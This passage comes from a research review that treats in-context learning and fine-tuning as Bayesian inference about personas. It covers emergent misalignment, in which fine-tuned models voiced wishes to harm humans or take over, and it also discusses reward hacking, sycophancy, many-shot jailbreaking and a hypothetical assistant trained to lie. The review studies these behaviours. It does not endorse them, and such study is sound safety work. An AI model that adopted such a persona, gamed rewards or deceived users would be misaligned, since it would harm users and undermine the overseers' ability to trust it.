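Because each patch depends on the question, comparing patches across questions could help show whether a prompt gives a model a persona. A fact about a birthplace matters for a few questions, but a persona should affect nearly all of them. If biographical facts in a prompt lead a model to adopt a character, the patches for unrelated questions, such as ones about politics, music and family, should have a sizeable part in common, beyond what irrelevant facts in the same format produce. The next step would be to check whether fine-tuning on the same biographical facts moves the weights in that shared direction. This would test the "same mechanism" claim much more directly than showing that a patch exists, and it looks feasible because the calculation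 already works on open language models.

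## In-context learning as inference about a hidden persona

The Bayesian account of in-context learning is that a model infers which hidden cause produced the examples in its prompt. This account does not require any particular mechanism, whereas the gradient descent account describes the steps by which a model might learn from the prompt. Most of the evidence for the Bayesian account comes from how answers change as examples accumulate. For personas, a simple Bayesian equation predicts those changes closely, but researchers disagree about whether that makes the updating Bayesian.

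### How pretraining could teach the inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model trained only to continue documents can learn from a list of examples because documents are coherent over long stretches. A short encyclopaedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict it well, the model has to infer a property of the whole document, which they call a concept, from the part already read. If a prompt gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was", the same ability leads the model to continue with "Polish".

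Xie and colleagues make this precise with artificial documents. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each one. The document's concept sets the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a prior sets how often each concept occurs. They assume a model fits such documents perfectly, so its prediction is an average over the concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. They then work out what this model would do with a prompt.

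Prompts don't look like pretraining documents. In a biography, a person's occupation follows their nationality, but in the prompt another person's name follows it. Such jumps are unlikely under the concept that generated the examples, and they can distort the comparison with rival concepts. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still infers the right concept if each example carries more information against every rival than the mismatch can cancel. They measure this information as the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the right concept. If each example provides 1.5 units against a rival and the mismatch cancels at most 1, the rival's likelihood relative to the right concept shrinks roughly as e^(−0.5n) over n examples, to 0.7% after ten. With only 0.8 units per example, the inference might still succeed, but the theorem would not guarantee it. Longer examples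 help because their information grows with length while the bound on the mismatch stays fixed.

Small transformers trained on these documents learned from examples in a prompt, and so did LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The concept structure of the training data was crucial to this. Since standard LSTMs have no attention layers, the LSTM result favours explaining in-context learning by the data rather than by attention's resemblance to a gradient step. The trained networks were also sensitive to the order of the examples, which matters to the dispute over whether the inference is Bayesian.

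A concept can be a document format, but *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) also lists the style of a text and the weights of a regression problem as possibilities. A persona fits the same scheme, and the evidence for it can be unrelated to its defining traits. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that language models inferred a persona from binary answers to nonsensical questions in their context. The models then acted on that persona in safety-related questions, although the earlier questions were unrelated in meaning to the bad behaviour. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because an answer is evidence for a persona whenever that persona is more likely than the alternatives to give it.

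### The belief dynamics model

Xie and colleagues' theorem is about the limit as the number of examples grows. Bigelow and colleagues wanted to predict the whole curve, from the first example to the point where the persona is fully established. Their belief dynamics model has only two hypotheses, a target persona and everything else, and tracks the log-odds between them.

Later examples count for less in this model because earlier studies of long prompts found that the loss on each new example falls as a power law in the number of examples already seen. If the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, then the total from N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α).

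The model also covers activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. To find the vector, they recorded activations for questions with the persona's answer and with the opposite answer, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose that the log-odds of the persona are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Adding m times the vector then raises the log-odds by a fixed multiple of m, whatever the prompt contains. Because this shift does not depend on the prompt, they treat it as a change in the prior. The complete equation is

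log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, with no examples and no steering. γ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. The steering strength is m, which is negative when the vector pushes away from the persona, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of m. The probability of an answer in character is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

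This example uses prior log-odds of −6, γ = 2 and α = ½, so the evidence from N examples is 2√N. The last column also includes steering, which adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

The first example adds 2 to the log-odds and the sixteenth only about 0.25, yet the probability rises fastest in the middle of the table. The same steering adds less than 2 percentage points with no examples and 38 points with four. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

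N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This is 9 without steering, 4 with steering of +2, and 16 with steering of −2. When a prompt barely affects a model, adding a few more examples or modestly steering the activations may therefore be enough to change its behaviour completely.

### What the persona experiments measured

Bigelow and colleagues used five persona data sets of 1,000 yes-or-no items each. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona answers "yes" to half of the items in each set, so a model that learned to always answer "yes" would do no better than chance. The researchers put up to 128 items, all answered in character, into the prompt as earlier turns of a conversation and recorded the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a new item.

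Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average answers at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at strengths they had left out. The correlation between prediction and result averaged 0.98 over the five data sets. They also predicted the number of examples needed to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to match a persona, and the equation fitted it equally well.

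The equation described the effects of steering only within limits. When the added vector was too large, answers fell back towards chance even after a long prompt. In some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the persona in a way that adding a single vector cannot affect, or that their method failed to find the right vector.

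The best evidence in these experiments is that the effects of prompts and steering add up on the log-odds scale. A given amount of steering replaced a predictable number of examples, as expected if both act on the same inference. However, the experiments did not test fine-tuning, and the equation has no term for it. Extending the model to training, as Berczi and colleagues do, requires separate evidence.

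The experiments also leave open what the hidden cause is. The same equation predicted results with a correlation of 0.96 on a task that involved no character, where the model had to learn permuted sentiment labels for financial sentences. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model has inferred who is speaking, because it may have inferred only how to answer this type of question. Questions of a different type would distinguish these possibilities, which is why the biographical experiments test the model on topics that the examples do not mention.

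Another limitation is that every example favoured the target persona. If the model weighs evidence, eight examples for a persona and eight equally strong ones against it should leave the log-odds close to where they started. We would learn more about updating by testing that prediction than by plotting another smooth curve from one-sided examples.

### Post-training as a change of prior

A low probability for a persona can mean that the model considers the persona unlikely or that it does not know how the persona would answer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, separate the two with a formula for the probability of the next correct example after n examples:

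p = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

The prior probability of the demonstrated task is ρ₊, and P₊ is the probability of a correct example if that is the task. For the alternatives, the same quantities are ρ₋ and P₋. One example has the effect of K ideal Bayesian updates. The formula averages P₊ and P₋, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the demonstrated task and the alternatives.

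Suppose ρ₊ is 1%, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.3 and K is 1. Each example triples the odds, as in the two-persona table at the start, and the probability of a correct example rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight. If training lowers the prior to 0.01%, the demonstrated task overtakes the alternative after a little more than eight examples instead of four, but the probability still levels off at 0.9. If training instead causes a loss of knowledge that lowers P₊ to 0.5, no number of examples can bring the probability above 0.5.

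Arora and colleagues first applied the formula to small transformers. Following Xie and colleagues, they had pretrained these networks on artificial documents from five hidden Markov models. They then fine-tuned the networks on documents from only one of the five. Small amounts of training moved the prior strongly towards the favoured source and left the networks' knowledge of the others largely in place, but with enough fine-tuning that knowledge declined. Larger networks needed more training before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more of the networks' knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. It even lowered the probabilities the networks gave to typical documents from the favoured source.

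Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The further training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour and of three personas. With enough examples in the prompt, their posterior probability still rose to its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that this kind of training changes the model's prior over tasks but leaves its knowledge of them in place. This would explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples in the prompt overcomes a model's safety training.

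If fine-tuning generally worked like this, it would fit well with the idea that training and prompts act on the same odds. But the evidence from real models comes from one pair of models, and the prior is a fitted constant that nobody measured directly. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction training may leave knowledge intact only because it uses much less computation than pretraining. In their artificial experiments, heavier training did affect knowledge, which supports this explanation.

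### Whether the updating is Bayesian

An S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. Language models use the softmax function to convert internal scores into probabilities. When there are two possible answers, the probability of each is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Any process that steadily raises the score for "yes" relative to "no" will therefore produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not it involves weighing hypotheses.

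Comparisons by Arora and colleagues show that the shape of a learning curve is weak evidence for Bayesian learning, because other formulas fit about as well. They fitted four formulas to seven instruction-trained models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The average relative error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. The Bayesian formula did better on a harder test with the artificial documents, where they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. Its error was 0.049, and the best of the other formulas had an error of 0.062. They call their results compatible with Bayesian learning and do not claim to have proved it. That seems fair, since predicting the rest of a curve from its start is stronger evidence than closely fitting the whole curve.

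Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a consequence of Bayesian inference that does not depend on the shape of a curve. The property applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. When a model generates imaginary data and adds them to its prompt, it learns nothing new, so its predictions should stay the same on average.

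Suppose a coin has landed heads five times and tails three times. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a probability of 6/10 on the next toss. An imagined head would raise this to 7/11, and an imagined tail would lower it to 6/11. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. If a model instead moved to 0.70 after an imagined head and 0.55 after an imagined tail, the average would be 0.64, so its estimate would rise on average without any new data.

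Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three kinds of artificial data from simple, known sources. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted in longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

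The result rules out exact Bayesian inference by those models only under the assumption that order is irrelevant. Order matters in ordinary text and in the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, so a reasoner that had learned from such data could expect later items to differ from earlier ones. The drift is also compatible with approximate updating over short prompts, which is all that the persona curves require. But any model that assigns probabilities token by token also assigns a probability to every whole text, and its next-token predictions are correct conditional probabilities under that assignment. Every language model is therefore Bayesian in a loose sense, and the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference has content only if its advocates state the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods before they see the results.

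Another challenge comes from a 2023 study in which Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of rules and varied the number of rules. Suppose a network has trained only on lines with slopes of 2 and −1, and then receives points near a line with a slope of 1.5. The Bayes-optimal response, given its training data, is to use 2, the closer of the two slopes. A network that had learned to fit lines in general would use roughly 1.5. Transformers trained on few rules picked from those rules, while transformers trained on many fitted new ones. Raventós and colleagues called fitting new rules non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training data.

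Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that both behaviours are Bayesian, with different priors. The memorising strategy has a prior over only the rules in the training set, and the generalising strategy has a prior over the whole range from which those rules came. They then treat pretraining itself as a choice between the strategies. After N training steps,

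log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in loss) − (its penalty for complexity)

The generalising strategy is simpler, so it leads early in training. Memorising predicts the training data better, so it can overtake generalising later, but this takes longer when there are more rules to memorise. The network's prediction is the average of the two strategies, weighted by these odds.

With three fitted constants across 11 training runs, this formula predicted the networks' outputs closely. In regression it explained 97% of the variation on average over many versions of the experiment, and it did about equally well on two other tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy, so that part of the prior did not come from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, which makes their reply more than a relabelling. The evidence is limited,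 however, to small networks and tasks with only two serious candidate strategies. They conclude that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and their own include a preference for simple strategies and evidence that accumulates with diminishing returns.

Their formula for training has the same power-law term as the formula for persona prompts, but N counts training steps in the first and examples in the second. The similarity is suggestive, but the hypotheses differ, because pretraining here selects a way of learning from prompts and a persona prompt selects a character.

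### What such models believe

Matching predictions are also ambiguous because different beliefs can produce them. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) describe two priors for a regression problem. After one observation, both give the same average prediction for every input, but one posterior has a single peak and the other has several. A researcher who compared only average predictions could not tell which posterior a network had.

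Aswadi and colleagues recover a network's beliefs by having it continue a prompt many times at length. For a network trained on coin tosses, the share of heads in each completed sequence is one sample of the coin's bias, and together the samples approximate the network's posterior. When a prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the correct posterior. With an empty prompt, they recovered the prior from training. The shift from memorising to generalising also appeared in the recovered beliefs. On regression prompts unlike the training data, the recovered posterior matched neither strategy, and they could not determine whether the network or the method was responsible.

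The method depends on long generated sequences eventually behaving like exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues found that a similar property fails in language models, so the method may not carry over to them, and Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know whether it does. They propose instead to train a small network on a mixture of personas and track its beliefs before, during and after exposure to bad examples. Because the correct posterior would be known, this experiment could show whether a prompt and a training set shift the same beliefs.

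In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside language models. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian's recommendation at close to the chance rate of one in three. Fine-tuning on users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, raised it to 84%.

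A pretrained model can therefore fail to infer a hidden preference that its prompt reveals, so the inference that Xie and colleagues describe is not automatic. The result also complicates the view of fine-tuning as a change of prior. A different prior would at most have changed the model's starting point, but here fine-tuning changed how the model used the evidence in its prompt.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a simple linear formula to read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. The model trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations had estimates closer to the Bayesian's own. Transferring these estimates to the other model improved its recommendations, but they remained worse than the first model's. So the estimates had some effect on behaviour, but the two models also differed in how they turned estimates into choices. This is direct evidence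 that a language model can represent an inferred quantity internally in a task it was trained to do. The persona experiments provide no comparable evidence, except that steering worked.

### Why regression fits both accounts

In linear regression, a model can do Bayesian inference by gradient descent. Suppose that each weight of the hidden rule comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the targets contain normal noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior for the weights w. Its mean is the w that minimises

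Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is ridge regression, the generalising strategy in the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. The first term rewards a good fit to the examples, and the second, which comes from the prior, keeps the weights small. The function is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so gradient descent with small enough steps will reach it.

In the earlier example, the input (1,0) had target 2, the input (0,1) had target 4, and the new input was (1,1). If σ² = 1, the first weight minimises (w₁ − 2)² + w₁² and the second minimises (w₂ − 4)² + w₂². This gives w = (1,2), so the Bayesian prediction for the new input is 3. One gradient step from zero on the plain squared error, with a learning rate of 1, also gave these weights and this prediction. If σ² = 3, the Bayesian weights shrink to (0.5, 1), and a gradient step with a learning rate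 of ½ gives the same weights, so taking a smaller step has the same effect as assuming noisier data.

One step is enough here because the two inputs are orthogonal and equally long. In general, getting close to the Bayesian answer takes more steps, or the preconditioned steps of Ahn and colleagues. Bayes' rule determines which answer is best given the prior and the noise, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. If a transformer's predictions match ridge regression, that supports the Bayesian description but doesn't show whether the network takes gradient steps or computes the answer some other way.

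Bayesian inference and the gradient step agree only on the average prediction. In the example, Bayesian inference also gives a variance of ½ for each weight, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the rule, while a gradient step gives only a single set of weights. The agreement also depends on the prior. For the network trained only on slopes 2 and −1, the Bayesian answer for points that fit a slope near 1.5 is close to 2, but gradient descent on the squared error moves towards 1.5 and would reach 2 only by overshooting. Choosing among a few distinct personas is more like this case than like ridge regression, so the compatibility found in regression may not extend to personas.

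## Fine-tuning as evidence about the same personas

A prompt can make a persona more likely by showing how that persona would answer. Training examples may do the same, with an effect that lasts after the examples are gone. The main evidence for this is that training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on many others, in ways that make sense if the model has inferred something about the speaker. But fine-tuning and in-context learning would be the same inference only if gradient descent updated on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule does, and it resembles Bayes' rule only partly.

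### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the behaviour of a chat product such as Anthropic's Claude depends mostly on one simulated character. A model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's side of each conversation. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, do not claim the idea is original, and aim to name it and collect the evidence.

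One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. Descriptions of a character can serve as evidence too. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not been trained on any demonstrations of this.

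Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a pretrained model has a distribution over hypotheses about where a text comes from, such as who wrote it. Training on a response raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite. The fine-tuned model predicts text using the updated distribution. If this were exactly right, fine-tuning and in-context learning would solve the same inference problem.

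Marks and colleagues consider the strict view somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with coin flips. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that breaks off just before the result of a coin flip. In it, the user promises to ask a harmless probability question if the coin lands heads and to request help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. If training had only changed the model's estimate of the Assistant's character, it should not have changed the model's prediction of a coin flip in a user's message. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but that would be a departure from simple conditioning.

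The biggest question they leave open is how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. Training might also add a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Both would give the same answers, but only the lying Alice would be likely to deceive users about other things.

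### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for persona selection is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from the original work, and a second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They excluded answers that scored below 30 for coherence and classed the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 50. Training on similar but secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it.

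Misalignment rates vary with the model, the training data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport respectively, using 168 questions outside the training subject and eight answers to each. The paper also measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The average increases on ten validation pairs were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. Such close agreement would be expected if all three training sets favoured the same persona, but the evidence is limited because the fixed answers came from the medical model and there were only ten pairs.

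Persona selection explains the effect by a likelihood ratio. A competent and honest assistant rarely puts a security flaw into code without mentioning it, while a malicious character does so more often. Each insecure response is therefore evidence of malice, which affects answers on every subject. The misalignment rates alone don't show that this happened, because a rate of 30% could come from a model that adopts a malicious persona in 30% of its answers or from a single persona that is harmful 30% of the time.

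Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on answers that expressed harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Since the data contained no harmful behaviour to copy, the result favours an inference about the speaker over simple imitation. But it is not obvious why bad taste should be evidence of malice. Before training, researchers could prompt the model to play the Assistant and various hostile characters, and check whether any of the hostile characters is more likely to give the odd answers. Without such a check, an advocate of persona selection can explain almost any result by inventing a suitable character.

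### Inoculation prompting

If training examples work as evidence about a character, a model should learn different things from the same response when it is given in different circumstances. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to every training example. They used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and removed it before testing. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same prompt also worked for the odd aesthetic preferences and for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

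In Bayesian reasoning, this pattern is called explaining away. When an observation has two possible causes, learning that one was present weakens the evidence for the other. Suppose an honest assistant writes insecure code in response to 1% of ordinary requests, and a malicious one does so for 50%. One insecure response then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, the honest assistant might supply it 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%. The same code then multiplies the odds of malice by only about 1.06, because the request makes insecure code likely from either assistant.

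This account predicts that a prompt will work only if it explains the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt stating that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a closely matched placebo that did not mention errors did not. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the fine-tuning prompts included "You are Bob", the model learned to write in capitals but largely failed to pick up Spanish as a general habit. "You are Bob" had this effect only after the model had learned that Bob writes in Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing the model from learning capitals, for reasons that remain unclear.

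Inoculation doesn't fully remove the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues had also found that several system prompts could bring the misalignment back. A model that had fully attributed the insecure code to the training instruction would have no reason to misbehave under a harmless prompt. The GPT-4.1 models may instead have learned to associate misalignment with system prompts in general, which is a cruder lesson than explaining away would produce.

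### One equation for training and context

Bigelow and colleagues' belief dynamics equation covers prompts and activation steering. Adding a term for fine-tuning, along the lines that Berczi and colleagues propose, gives

log-odds of the persona = pretraining prior + training evidence + context evidence

In the earlier illustration, the persona had prior log-odds of −6, and N examples in the prompt added 2√N. Suppose fine-tuning adds 4, so that the log-odds are −2 with no examples in the prompt.

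| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds, untrained | Probability, untrained | Log-odds, trained | Probability, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 98% |

The untrained model shows the persona in 50% of its answers after nine examples, and the trained model does so after one. With an empty prompt, the trained model shows it in only 12% of its answers, so a test without examples could miss most of the training's effect.

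The equation leads to five predictions.

- A model should be able to reach the same personas by prompting and by fine-tuning, and a persona with a low prior should need more evidence by either route.
- As evidence accumulates, the probability of the persona should follow an S-shaped curve, whether the evidence comes from training or from a prompt.
- The effects should add up. On the log-odds scale, the trained model should stay the same distance ahead of the untrained one at every prompt length.
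- Contrary evidence should cancel. Examples in a prompt should be able to undo training for a persona, and training should be able to undo examples in a prompt.
- There should be a stable exchange rate. If a training example is worth half as much as the same example in a prompt for one persona, it should be worth about half as much for others.

The exchange rate has to compare amounts of evidence rather than numbers of examples, because examples in a prompt have diminishing returns. Training that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the number of examples needed to reach a 50% probability from nine to four. Adding another 2 lowers it to one, and a further 2 lowers it to zero. Each equal addition therefore saves fewer examples (five, then three, then one), although the exchange rate in log-odds stays the same.

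Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on additivity in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, while an instruction in the training prompts asked for one of the traits. They then measured how much training had changed each of eight traits, with and without the instruction. Over 32 comparisons, the ratio of the change without the instruction to the change with it was consistently close to 1 and fell slightly for the largest changes. This is what we would expect if the effects of training and the instruction add, though the paper measured them as trait scores from 0 to 100 instead of log-odds.

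To explain inoculation, the training term has to depend on the prompts used in training. Under the plain sum, a system prompt would only add context evidence during training, so each response would still favour the malicious persona by the same likelihood ratio, and the training term would be as large as without the prompt. Explaining away allows the term to depend on the prompt, because a request for insecure code changes how probable the code is under each persona.

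Wichers and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no reasoning about causes. They assume that training continues until the model shows a trait as strongly as the training data do, so a prompt that already elicits the trait leaves less for training to change. In the illustrative case, suppose training stops when the persona reaches log-odds of 4 on the training prompts. If the persona starts at −6, training has to add 10, or only 2 if the prompts contain an instruction that adds 8. Without the instruction, the inoculated model is then at −4, a probability of 1.8%, compared with 98% for the model trained without inoculation.

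The gap account predicts that prompts that elicit more bad behaviour before training will also prevent more of it from spreading. Wichers and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, excessive agreement with users, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The correlations between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed for one model, Qwen-2-7B. None of the prompts elicited reward hacking from it before training, yet several inoculated well. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of instruction training.

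One of the best prompts for Qwen-2-7B was a single worked example of reward hacking. It also worked well for Mixtral, an instruction-trained model, and again elicited no hacking before training. This is hard to reconcile with the gap account. Explaining away could be the reason if the example made hacking look like part of the task, but then it should have elicited some hacking too. The result does show that an example in a prompt can change what a model learns from training on similar examples, and any joint model of in-context learning and fine-tuning has to explain this.

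### Whether gradient descent updates like Bayes' rule

The joint equation treats a training run as a quantity of evidence. A theoretical argument for this relies on the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses a few randomly chosen examples, so the gradient varies from step to step. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a low point of the loss. Under simplifying assumptions, the values they take over a long run approximate a sample from a Bayesian posterior over weights.

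This argument gives only limited support because it concerns the long-run behaviour of the weights, whereas persona experiments often stop after a few epochs. It also doesn't explain how a posterior over billions of weights relates to the probability of a particular character. Two sets of weights could fit the training answers equally well but give different answers to other questions.

A simple case shows where gradient descent and Bayes' rule agree and where they differ. Suppose that training can change only one number, the log-odds z of a persona, and that π is the corresponding probability. The model gives a training response the probability

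πP₊ + (1 − π)P₋

where P₊ is the probability of the response under the persona and P₋ its probability under the alternative. A gradient step on the negative logarithm of this expression changes z by

Δz = η(π′ − π)

Here π′ is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule would give the persona after this response, and η is the learning rate. Bayes' rule would change z by log(P₊/P₋). The gradient step always changes z in the same direction, towards whichever persona better predicts the response, and this is the main sense in which fine-tuning is conditioning.

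The two updates differ in size, however. If a response is three times as likely under the persona, Bayes' rule adds 1.1 to the log-odds whatever the starting point. The gradient step depends on π. If π is 1%, the posterior is 2.9% and the step is 0.019η. If π is 50%, the posterior is 75% and the step is 0.25η, about 13 times as large. The steps become small again near certainty. In this toy model, a training example therefore doesn't change the log-odds by a fixed amount, so no constant ratio can convert training examples into in-context examples. A real network spreads the change over many weights and might behave better or worse than this.

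Repeated passes over the same examples also continue to raise z as long as π′ is greater than π, even though under Bayes' rule they would add no evidence. Treating the number of passes as part of the evidence would make the evidence depend on more than the data.

Bayesian updating and gradient descent differ most clearly on mixed data. If half the training responses favour a persona and half oppose it equally strongly, the evidence cancels under Bayes' rule and the log-odds return to the prior, −6 in the illustrative case. Gradient descent run to convergence in the one-number model ends at a probability of 50%, whatever the prior was, because an equal mixture fits the data best. Fine-tuning real models on balanced evidence about an initially unlikely persona could therefore show which description is closer, with the same examples in a prompt as the comparison.

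In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined how much training choices matter. They fine-tuned five models of different designs to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable, on one subject. They then measured the same behaviour on others. To compare the rates, they used the probit transform, which stretches a probability scale near 0 and 1 much as log-odds do:

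probit(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to one line. All 14 fits in their main comparison explained at least 90% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along its line. This supports the idea of a common hidden cause. If one persona governs answers on several subjects, its influence on all of them should grow together, and a higher learning rate should only make it grow sooner. However, the lines do not transfer perfectly to new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted results for a model they had left out, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice.

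Restricting training to certain layers changed the line itself. After training on unsafe medical advice, updating only the bottom three layers gave a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself advice, while updating only the top three gave 0.37. If the rates on medical and do-it-yourself questions both started at 50% and the medical rate rose to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to 74% with the first slope and 64% with the second. Slopes for unsafe advice were lower in all ten pairs of subjects when only the top layers were updated. For sycophancy, however, the choice of layers made little difference, and rates on new subjects roughly equalled those on the training subject.

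The same data can therefore produce the same unsafe advice on the training subject but different amounts of it on other subjects, depending on which layers are trained. A Bayesian could say that each choice of layers has its own prior over what the network can learn. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that in-context learning and fine-tuning perform the same inference. The prior for fine-tuning would depend on a choice that prompting doesn't involve, since a prompt always acts through the whole network as pretraining left it.

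Conditioning also requires that the right hypothesis already exist in the model. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether later training mostly brings out existing abilities. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch. Choosing among characters the model could already simulate does not explain this kind of learning. This objection matters less for personas made of familiar traits, such as malice or a famous identity.

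### Spread without a general persona

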